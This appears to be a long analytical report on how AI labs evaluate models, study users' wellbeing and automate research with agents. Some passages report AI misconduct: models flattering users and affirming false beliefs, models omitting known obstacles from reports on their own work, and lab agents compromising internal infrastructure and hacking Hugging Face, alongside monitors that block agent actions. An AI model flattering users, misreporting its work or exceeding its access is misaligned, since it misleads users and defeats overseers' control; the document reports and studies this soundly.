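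No published study appears to have compared how well evaluations built by engineers and those built by researchers predict a model's performance in use, so the claim about engineers is untested.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compares the criteria that different groups would use to judge a model's answers. Subject experts relied on their specialist knowledge, while ordinary users cared more about clear presentation and finding out what they needed to know. AI models often suggested generic criteria. So it matters who writes the criteria, but the paper doesn't establish whose criteria best predict success in use, and it doesn't compare engineers with researchers.

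There is also some evidence that consulting users makes test questions more realistic. In *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) worked with social workers in American schools who use a chatbot to prepare for conversations with teachers. An AI model wrote two sets of test prompts, using three examples from social workers for both. For one set, it also used a detailed template, completed with social workers' help, that described who uses the chatbot and what they write about.

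Five of the six social workers who reviewed the prompts preferred the set from the template. Several pointed out that the other prompts often described an isolated incident, such as a teacher who didn't help a child open a snack. One explained that they would normally collect more observations and look for a pattern before asking a chatbot. This resembles the problem with single orders, and here real users noticed it. An automatic measure of writing style did not detect the difference in style that they saw. There were only six reviewers, and each read five prompts from each set, so the result is suggestive at best. Truong and colleagues had an AI model write both sets, so the study supports asking users, regardless of who builds the test.

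The audits support the claim that a test is likely to generalise poorly if nobody has found out what its users do, and that its scores may be wrong if nobody has tried to fool the grader. This is narrower than the claim about engineers, because a lab can assign both jobs to people with any title. Running an agent that does nothing through a test takes very little time, and Microsoft Design suggests that a team can test an idea on a handful of users in an afternoon.

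Comparing existing benchmarks by their builders' jobs would not settle the wider claim, because engineers and researchers tend to test different things. If engineers build most coding benchmarks and psychologists build most tests of emotional support, a difference in quality could come from the subject rather than the builders' jobs. A fair study would randomly assign teams of engineers, researchers or both to build a test for the same product, with the same budget. It would then run several AI agents on every test and check which test's scores best matched the agents' success with real users.

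## Research on users' wellbeing inside AI labs

A benchmark can't test whether someone is better off after talking to a chatbot every evening for a month. OpenAI and Anthropic have been studying this since at least 2025, with help from clinicians and academics, and some of their findings have changed how they train and test models. But they know much more about what people say to chatbots than about what happens to them afterwards, and much of the apparent evidence of harm could have other explanations.

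### Who uses chatbots for emotional support

OpenAI started by studying its existing records of ChatGPT conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint project with the MIT Media Lab that covered more than 3 million of them. An AI model, rather than a person, read each conversation and answered narrow questions about it, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether ChatGPT had called them "honey".

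The researchers looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even in this group, most people rarely or never showed most of the signs of emotional use, but a few showed them in more than half their conversations. An average would hide those few. If 990 users out of 1,000 never sought emotional support and the other ten did so in 60% of their conversations, the average would be 0.6%.

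*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (Anthropic, 2025) also found that emotional use was uncommon. It applied a similar automatic method to about 4.5 million conversations and classed 2.9% as emotional, a category that included coaching and advice about other people. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. Claude resisted what the user wanted in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations. Users' language was typically slightly more positive in their last three messages than in their first three.

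The change in tone that Anthropic found reassuring may not mean much. As Anthropic itself points out, people often describe a problem first and discuss it more neutrally later. Someone who complains about their sister may well also sound happier after hearing that she is entirely to blame.

Around the same time, Anthropic began working with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on how Claude should respond to people who are struggling. The company used the findings to choose topics for consultation and joint testing, but did not report changing a model because of them.

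### A month with ChatGPT

Records can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone lonelier, so the OpenAI and MIT researchers also ran a randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results. The team recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and received $100 for completing the study.

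The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of ChatGPT: text, a professional-sounding voice, or a more emotionally expressive voice. They also randomly assigned the kind of conversation. Some participants got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, some got an impersonal one, and the rest chose their own. Standard questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", or compulsive use that damages the rest of someone's life.

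On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effects, because everyone in the trial used it. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could have caused the changes. Phang and colleagues say they would add a group without a chatbot next time.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers had not assigned the amount of time beyond the daily minimum, so the extra time may not have caused these changes. For example, someone whose best friend moved away during the study might see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more. The link was also fairly weak. The correlation between total time and the change in socialising was −0.217, so time accounted for less than 5% of the variation.

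Phang and colleagues' study shows how such correlations can mislead. People who socialised little at the start tended to use ChatGPT more, and people who used it more tended to socialise less by the end. Yet the least sociable people tended to socialise more by the end than they had at the start, the opposite of what these correlations might suggest. One likely reason is regression to the mean. Someone who fills in the first questionnaire during an unusually solitary week will probably score closer to normal a month later, whether or not the chatbot has any effect.

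The comparison between text and voice is better evidence because the researchers assigned people to each at random. After they adjusted for time spent, the voice users were less lonely and less dependent than the text users, although these advantages shrank with heavy use. But the adjustment compares people who spent the same amount of time, and those groups were not formed at random. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people with text averaged 4.4, so someone who spent ten minutes a day typing was more unusual than someone who spent ten minutes talking.

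Still, the trial could have saved OpenAI from making the voice colder without helping anyone, as a company that relied on its usage records might have done. In ordinary use, most signs of emotion were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers decided who used voice, they found no clear evidence that it made conversations more emotional. Presumably, people who want emotional contact choose to talk instead of type.

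Fang and colleagues' report came out about a month before the GPT-4o update that flattered users, but it did not change that launch because OpenAI's checks did not yet cover emotional reliance.

### What clinicians changed at OpenAI

OpenAI consulted more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors for the work described in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The work focused on psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI.

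For each subject, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to good and bad answers and had outside experts review it. An answer was "undesired" if it did not fully comply with the guide. For example, if a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts, ChatGPT should take the fear seriously without affirming the belief. The guide on emotional reliance had to distinguish ordinary enjoyment from an attachment that displaces a person's relationships or obligations. Clinicians also wrote ideal answers and rated about 1,800 real ones.

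| Subject | Users showing possible signs in a given week | Acceptable answers on OpenAI's automatic test, August to October 2025 | Undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% to 92% | 39% fewer |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 77% to 91% | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 50% to 97% | 42% fewer |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people would have been suicidal or delusional without it.

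The estimates are also uncertain because the conditions are rare. Suppose 700 of every million users have signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. For every million users, it would flag 630 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

The experts agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 71–77% of the time. If each had labelled half the answers undesired at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time, so their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. That is enough to tell a much better model from a worse one, but a score of 92% looks more precise than it is, because another group of psychiatrists might have set a different standard for an acceptable answer.

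OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company built the automatic tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This partly explains the large gains on those tests. If a teacher makes an exam out of the questions one student got wrong, almost any other student will do better on it. The clinicians' more modest figures are probably a better guide, although they compare the new model with GPT-4o rather than the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI also estimated that undesired answers in real use had fallen by 65% for the first two subjects and about 80% for emotional reliance.

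These figures all describe ChatGPT's answers. They don't show how many people called a crisis line or saw a doctor, which presumably mattered most to the clinicians.

The project led OpenAI to retrain ChatGPT's default model, make its Model Spec more explicit about delusions and real-world relationships, and add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future releases.

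In May 2026 OpenAI described a further step, "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise a risk of suicide or violence that only becomes clear over time. For example, a user might mention giving away their dog and, much later, ask how many pills are in a packet. In OpenAI's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, so an A/B test of users' reactions would not have given the company a reason to launch them.

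### Conversations that people like and may regret

Anthropic has found cases in which users' approval may be misleading. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for three risks: that Claude would give someone false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that should depend on their own values. The third category included people who had Claude write message after message to someone they were dating and apparently sent each one unchanged.

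Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told users they really were the victims of organised stalking. When milder cases were included, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one of the three risks, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

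Sharma and colleagues stressed that they had measured the potential for harm. Having Claude draft a break-up message could mean giving up one's own judgement, or it could be a sensible way for an anxious person to say what they mean, and the transcript may look the same either way. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users told Claude that they regretted sending messages it had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others may have felt the same regret without telling a chatbot.

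An AI model did the rating, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's. That is a generous standard for a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate and severe), because "mild" counts as close enough to "moderate", and the 8% figure depends on telling those two apart.

The most useful finding for a lab comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share fell well below average only when users had acted and regretted it, since people can't rate a conversation down for a mistake they haven't noticed.

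Training directly on such ratings could therefore make Claude worse. To see whether Anthropic's own training did this, the researchers tested one of its preference models, which score answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, collected 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger groups of answers. The share of picked answers that took over the user's judgement hardly changed as the groups grew, so the preference model was neither fixing the problem nor making it much worse.

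Sharma and colleagues recommended training that takes long-term outcomes into account, but did not report any change to Claude. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), published three months later, did report one. It covered only conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. Users objected to Claude's answers unusually often when they discussed relationships, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic in conversations where the user objected (18%, compared with 9%).

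Anthropic used this to make new training data. It wrote artificial conversations about relationships that contained the same kinds of pressure, had Claude give two answers to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them. It then gave Opus 4.7 real conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user, to test whether it would do the same. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and also improved on other subjects.

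Anthropic can't tell how much of this came from the new data, because much else changed between the two models. It would have had to train a second Opus 4.7 without the data to find out. But the research clearly affected what the engineers built. With only the overall rate of 9%, they would have known that Claude sometimes flatters people, but not that they should write training data in which a user argues about a boyfriend and keeps objecting.

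### What usage data can't show

Suppose two people each spend an hour a night telling a chatbot about their day. One is a widower practising for a phone call with a daughter he hasn't spoken to in years. The other has started cancelling dinners to get home to the chatbot. Neither tells the chatbot this, so the company's records look much the same for both. A user researcher could learn the difference by asking them.

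The records also leave out users' gender and experience with other chatbots, which ChatGPT did not collect. Phang and colleagues therefore could not account for these in their analysis of conversations, but they could ask participants in the trial. Those who had already used companion chatbots such as Character.ai, which are designed to act as friends or partners, tended to become more dependent on ChatGPT. This result was exploratory, so the earlier habit may not have been the cause, but it suggests studying these users next.

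Researchers also can't tell from a transcript what someone would have done without the chatbot. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, 22% of people mentioned another source of support, and some said they had turned to AI because they couldn't see or afford a professional. Mediocre advice might help a person who would otherwise get none, but harm one who would otherwise have called a doctor. Anthropic plans to interview people after they receive guidance, which should help, though people are not always right about what they would have done.

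People's own reports have other weaknesses. The 4,076 ChatGPT users who answered OpenAI's survey selected themselves by clicking on a pop-up, and someone who has lost touch with reality may sincerely report that the chatbot has helped them see the truth. Trials can avoid some of these problems. Sharma and colleagues cite two trials of sustained AI use. Neither found a lasting benefit to psychological wellbeing, which usage records can't measure because they show only whether people keep returning.

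User research can also reveal when steady use is a bad sign. *UX Matters*, by Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, describes a hypothetical hospital that installs an AI system to recommend treatments. They say the scenario is based on true events. Some clinicians resist the system because it adds to their work, and others accept its recommendations even when they are wrong. In the hospital's records, the second group would look like satisfied users. Liao and colleagues say user researchers could have identified clinicians' and patients' concerns before anyone chose the system's training data and tests.

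For that to happen, user researchers need to be involved when a lab trains its model. Microsoft Design's *The Great UXR Transformation* urges them to work on evaluation criteria and training data as well as screens and buttons, and to learn enough about language models to turn users' needs into something an engineer can test. For instance, it suggests trying five to ten tricky inputs with an engineer and adjusting the instructions on the spot. This is a good way to find obvious faults, but it can't show how using a chatbot for six months affects someone.

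### Should labs employ behavioural scientists?

In March 2026, Sacher, Michie and colleagues, a group of academics who are mostly behavioural scientists, published an open letter called *The missing discipline in AI* in Wellcome Open Research. Starling Insights' article of the same name (2026) reported on the first version on 27 March, and the academics revised the letter in June. They argue that a chatbot is in effect a behavioural intervention on a huge scale, because its tone, confidence and reassurance affect what people do even if everything it tells them is true. A chatbot that accurately explains a symptom could still reassure someone so much that they don't see a doctor.

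They want behavioural scientists involved in design, training and monitoring after release, not just in a final review. They also ask funders to pay for behavioural testing, researchers to develop shared measures of things like trust and reliance, and institutions to train people across disciplines. They respond to the objection that user researchers already do this by saying that user research is good at assessing usability and trust, while behavioural science has theories for predicting how repeated use will change people.

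One method they recommend, the micro-randomised trial, could test the reminders to take a break that OpenAI has added to long sessions. With users' consent, OpenAI could decide at random whether to show each reminder when it was due, then check whether the person stopped sooner or slept better. Each participant would provide dozens of comparisons, so a few hundred people might be enough to tell whether the reminders work.

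The letter is less convincing as a description of what labs do. Sacher and colleagues write that AI projects often lack behavioural expertise, but they surveyed no companies and cite none of the OpenAI or Anthropic studies. Behavioural scientists also stand to benefit from this conclusion. The complaint may well be fair for most companies that build on AI models, but OpenAI and Anthropic had begun this work by 2025.

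The work may also not need permanent staff. OpenAI got help from outside clinicians and worked with outside partners at MIT. Its network of nearly 300 doctors has experience in 60 countries, which a lab could hardly match with its own employees, and a lab needs a specialist in mania only occasionally. Outsiders may also find it easier to tell a lab that its product is harmful, since their careers don't depend on the company.

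But consultants mostly answer the questions a company asks them. Someone at OpenAI had to decide that emotional reliance was worth testing, turn the clinicians' disagreements into a guide, and persuade colleagues to use it before a launch. OpenAI introduced the test seven months after the report on the MIT trial. Anthropic's own staff did its research, and the company was describing models trained with the findings within about two months of the first conversations in the sample. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI was tackling harder problems and Anthropic doesn't say how many of its researchers trained in psychology. Still, people who work alongside the training team can plausibly get a finding used more quickly.

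The case for permanent staff is therefore strongest for a small team that knows when to consult a psychiatrist and can turn the answer into training data and a test. The team could also run studies too long for a short consultation, such as following the same volunteers for a year. The four-week trial was probably too short to show much change in wellbeing, as its authors admit.

Even if a lab hired such a team, outsiders might not be able to trust its results, because the lab chooses what to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some unflattering findings, including that users gave more thumbs-ups to conversations that might mislead them, but outsiders don't know what the labs have withheld. *Who's in Charge?* passed independent review to appear at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers could check its reasoning, but presumably not the private conversations.

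The MIT trial offers a partial solution. The researchers publicly registered their main questions before it began, so OpenAI could not have dropped an awkward result unnoticed. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published the instructions for their classifiers, which lets other companies look for the same problems in their own chatbots. Neither step would reveal a study that a lab ran privately and never registered.

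## AI agents that take over research and engineering tasks

AI agents now do a growing part of the research and engineering work at AI labs. In October 2026, OpenAI's researchers each ran agents for an average of the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, eleven times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day.

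When agents speed up some kinds of work, the rest becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a project writing code and running experiments, and 10 hours deciding what to try and judging the results. If agents make the coding and running five times as fast, the project takes 16 hours instead of 40, and deciding and judging grow from a quarter of the work to more than 60%. The lab would then be short of people with good judgement. If agents instead chose experiments well but wrote unreliable code, it would be short of engineers.

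### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

In *The jagged frontier*, a November 2026 report, OpenAI estimates that in October its agents independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The tasks were ones OpenAI's staff chose to give to agents, not a fixed test. For an earlier report in September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It has since updated the method, as the technology writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If the new version has the same exclusion, the 46% mostly covers work that is easy to check. It would include fixing a crashing program but might leave out investigating why a model flatters people, because nobody could be sure the agent's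 answer was right.

OpenAI acknowledges that the choice of tasks could also explain some of the improvement. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of debugging jobs and 10% of design jobs. If debugging makes up a fifth of the jobs people delegate, the overall success rate is 22%. If people learn what agents are good at and raise debugging's share to three-fifths, the rate rises to 46%, even with the same model. The choice of tasks could also hide some of the agents' progress, since OpenAI found in September that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before.

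The success rate varied a lot by type of work. The table adds figures from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

| Work | Share agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
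| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% |

Engineering tasks are at both the top and the bottom of this table. Watching a training run is a narrow job with clear warning signs, whereas code that serves a model has to be fast and fit into a large existing system. METR's first trial found that AI was little help to programmers on large projects they knew well, and something similar may be true of serving code.

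When an agent succeeds about half the time, somebody has to check which attempts worked, and this reduces the time saved. Suppose an agent attempts ten three-hour tasks and gets five right. If a researcher checks each one in 20 minutes and redoes the failures by hand, the agent saves almost 12 hours out of 30. If each check takes an hour, it saves only five. Tasks have to be much shorter for agents to succeed 80% of the time. Naam estimates a task length of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for impossible or ambiguous requests, and nine minutes at Google.

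Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers at OpenAI would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This suggests that demand for engineers as assistants may fall, though the programmers METR studied liked working with AI even when it slowed them down.

In another survey, OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team's staff they would give up to keep their agents for three months and, separately, what share of its computing power. The median answers were 40% of staff and 30% of computing power. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that researchers would miss a given share of their computing power more than the same share of their colleagues.

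### TasteVal: choosing experiments without writing code

If computing power is scarce, choosing experiments well is valuable. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from coding ability. Its eight open-ended tasks cover areas such as choosing training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts.

The model under test describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the result. The model, which never sees the code, then proposes another experiment. The model has 40 hours of computing time to get the best score it can.

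Jaffe and Sherburn gave the same tasks, coding agent and limits to 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. The model's score is

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{computing time the expert needed}}{\text{computing time the model needed}}$$

where both times are for reaching the same result, namely the final result of whichever did worse. If the expert took all 40 hours and the model had matched that result after 20, the multiplier is 2.

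Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its advantage could therefore be small, but the comparison was with the best expert on each task, who was presumably better than a typical one. Opus 5.5 also cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The experts could not use AI to design their experiments, so the result doesn't show that Opus 5.5 would beat an expert who was also using it.

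The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final results, relative to the experts', have doubled only about every 15 months. Recent models have therefore improved more in how quickly they reach a good result than in how good their final results are.

TasteVal also provides a small test of Bob McGrew's argument that researchers should write their own code. Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the tasks once by sending instructions to the coding agent and once by doing everything itself. Its multiplier was about the same with the work divided (0.84) as without (0.80), though the uncertainty is large enough to hide a considerable advantage either way. Working alone cost about half as much but made the model slightly more likely to chase improvements that were only noise. This is weak evidence about people, because the coding agent was a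 copy of the same model and may have understood its instructions unusually well.

### What TasteVal leaves out

TasteVal's largest omission is the choice of problem, which it assigns. *TastyBench*, another attempt to measure research taste, calls this choice strategic taste and compares it to choosing a mountain, while tactical taste is like choosing how to climb it. Someone at a lab has to decide whether to spend the next six months on better training data or on finding out why the model deceives people, and a high compute multiplier is of little use if they choose badly.

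TasteVal also supplies a clear and fast measure of progress, which researchers often have to invent. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks by withholding the scoring method, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never tried the messy versions, so they might have done worse too.

The tasks also don't seem to require much originality. An AI model compared 540 of the models' final submissions with the existing literature and found none with a truly new component. The most successful ones usually combined known methods. But the experts' submissions didn't contain any inventions either, so TasteVal can't show whether people are more original than the models.

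In a different kind of test, agents get a real research question and decide how to answer it. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based mainly at Princeton took the questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of AI and computing time to answer them. The papers' authors reviewed the agents' work and firmly rejected both attempts.

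The reviewers were impressed by several directions the agents proposed, but the agents soon dropped these on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. Their AI reviewers noticed many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats to the paper when they should have changed the research.

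Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the attempts, and they may have preferred their own approach. Still, the failures are informative because they had little to do with coding. In a November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. TasteVal and the Princeton test fit this description, since agents did very well when a program could score their work and badly when experts had to judge it.

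OpenAI's staff describe a similar limit. According to Infobae, the pre-training staff credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. People may overrate their own contributions, but the staff had no obvious reason to do so more for the September model than for the November one.

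### Which work will agents take over first?

One argument is that AI agents will take over research before engineering because experiments give quick feedback. A model can propose an experiment, see the result a few hours later and propose a better one, and its developers can reward it for doing this well. Opus 5.5's success on TasteVal supports this argument, as does the 58% success rate for analysis at OpenAI, more than twice the rate for serving code. But many research decisions don't get quick feedback. If a lab abandons an idea that would have taken three years to work, it may never find out that this was a mistake.

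Another argument is that agents will take over engineering before research because a computer can check code automatically. Agents have already replaced some of the help that OpenAI's engineers used to give. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, and in 2026 attendance fell so far that one team stopped holding them. But agents do worst at writing good serving code, which is also engineering. Passing tests is only part of that job, because code that works perfectly on one machine might become very slow when a million people use it.

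Automating only the more routine work could still matter a lot. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and that AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

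If both conclusions are right, a lab can nearly double its pace while people still supply the best ideas. But the cause of the acceleration is uncertain. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) points out that METR had no controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration.

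Both jobs may also turn into directing agents. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers already run at least four agents at once during their busiest moments, and more than a tenth run at least 16. At Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development, meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents had completed successfully over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

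Directing agents is probably the best description of how the working day is changing, but it takes different knowledge in different jobs. In an example from Anthropic, Claude finds and repairs the fault in a broken data pipeline, tests the repair, and leaves an engineer to decide whether to deploy it. To decide well, the engineer has to know what else depends on the pipeline. A researcher deciding whether to follow up an agent's experiment needs to be able to tell whether a two-point gain is more than noise. Although both spend the day reading agents' reports, neither could easily do the other's job.

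None of these predictions fully matches the figures. Agents seem to first take over work that has a clear goal and can be checked quickly, whether researchers or engineers used to do it. For now, this makes it harder to find people who can choose a problem and judge an ambiguous result, as many of the employers MATS interviewed expected. Engineers who understand a large production system also remain hard to replace.

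Nobody knows how long this will last. One OpenAI researcher told the company they had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would continue. Recent forecasts have been both too low and too high. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Naam calculates that projections from benchmarks overstate by a factor of 33 the length of task that OpenAI's agents can reliably do.

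### Who checks the safety research?

Much safety research cannot be checked quickly. For example, an afternoon's experiment cannot establish whether a model will stay honest once it is far more capable. This makes safety work a poor candidate for early automation and makes agents' mistakes harder to notice.

Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE to measure how well models judge such work. It consists of 92 pairs of proposals for safety experiments, all written with the help of Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced safety researchers decided which proposal in each pair was better, and Anthropic looked for cases where they agreed. It estimates that another human researcher would give the same answer 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so even people in the field often disagree.

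The benchmark is small, and it records researchers' preferences rather than which experiments turned out to be useful. Opus 5.5's skill on TasteVal also doesn't show that it would be a good safety researcher. One of the people behind *TASTE* wrote on LessWrong that it is uncertain how well good taste on checkable problems carries over to problems that are hard to check.

Even when an experiment is well chosen, someone has to judge whether the result is sound. Suppose an agent tests a new training method and reports that the model deceived users in 4% of conversations instead of 6%. If repeating the training with another random seed can move the figure by three percentage points, the improvement may be luck. The strongest experts in TasteVal measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any smaller gain. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different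 seed.

A reviewer can't rely on the agent's report alone. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An agent running a safety evaluation, for example, might not mention that a third of the test conversations failed to load. The score would look normal, and a reviewer would have to open the logs to discover that it covered only the other two-thirds.

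Mistakes get published even in mathematics, where they are easier to find. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI. A mistake in an evaluation of deception could easily go unnoticed for months, because there is no proof to check line by line.

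Automatic monitoring is meant to catch agents that misbehave, so it would not block an agent that honestly runs a badly designed experiment. Anthropic's internal platform had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once, far too many for people to watch. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), the platform's monitors examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000.

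Labs need people for both problems. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and disclosed that they had also hacked Hugging Face. It paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while staff tightened the controls. The working time OpenAI recorded for safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, through new hires and transfers from other research, and grew faster after the July incident. By OpenAI's own records, human safety work there has so far increased along with automation.

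It may become harder to find people who can do this work well. Researchers often learn to recognise a bad experiment by running one and finding out what went wrong, as Hugging Face's staff did with their random-seed bug. Beginners will get less of this practice if agents do the debugging. A lab could replace some of it by planting errors in a few of the agents' reports and asking junior staff to find them. Giving the same reports to senior reviewers would also show how many errors they miss.
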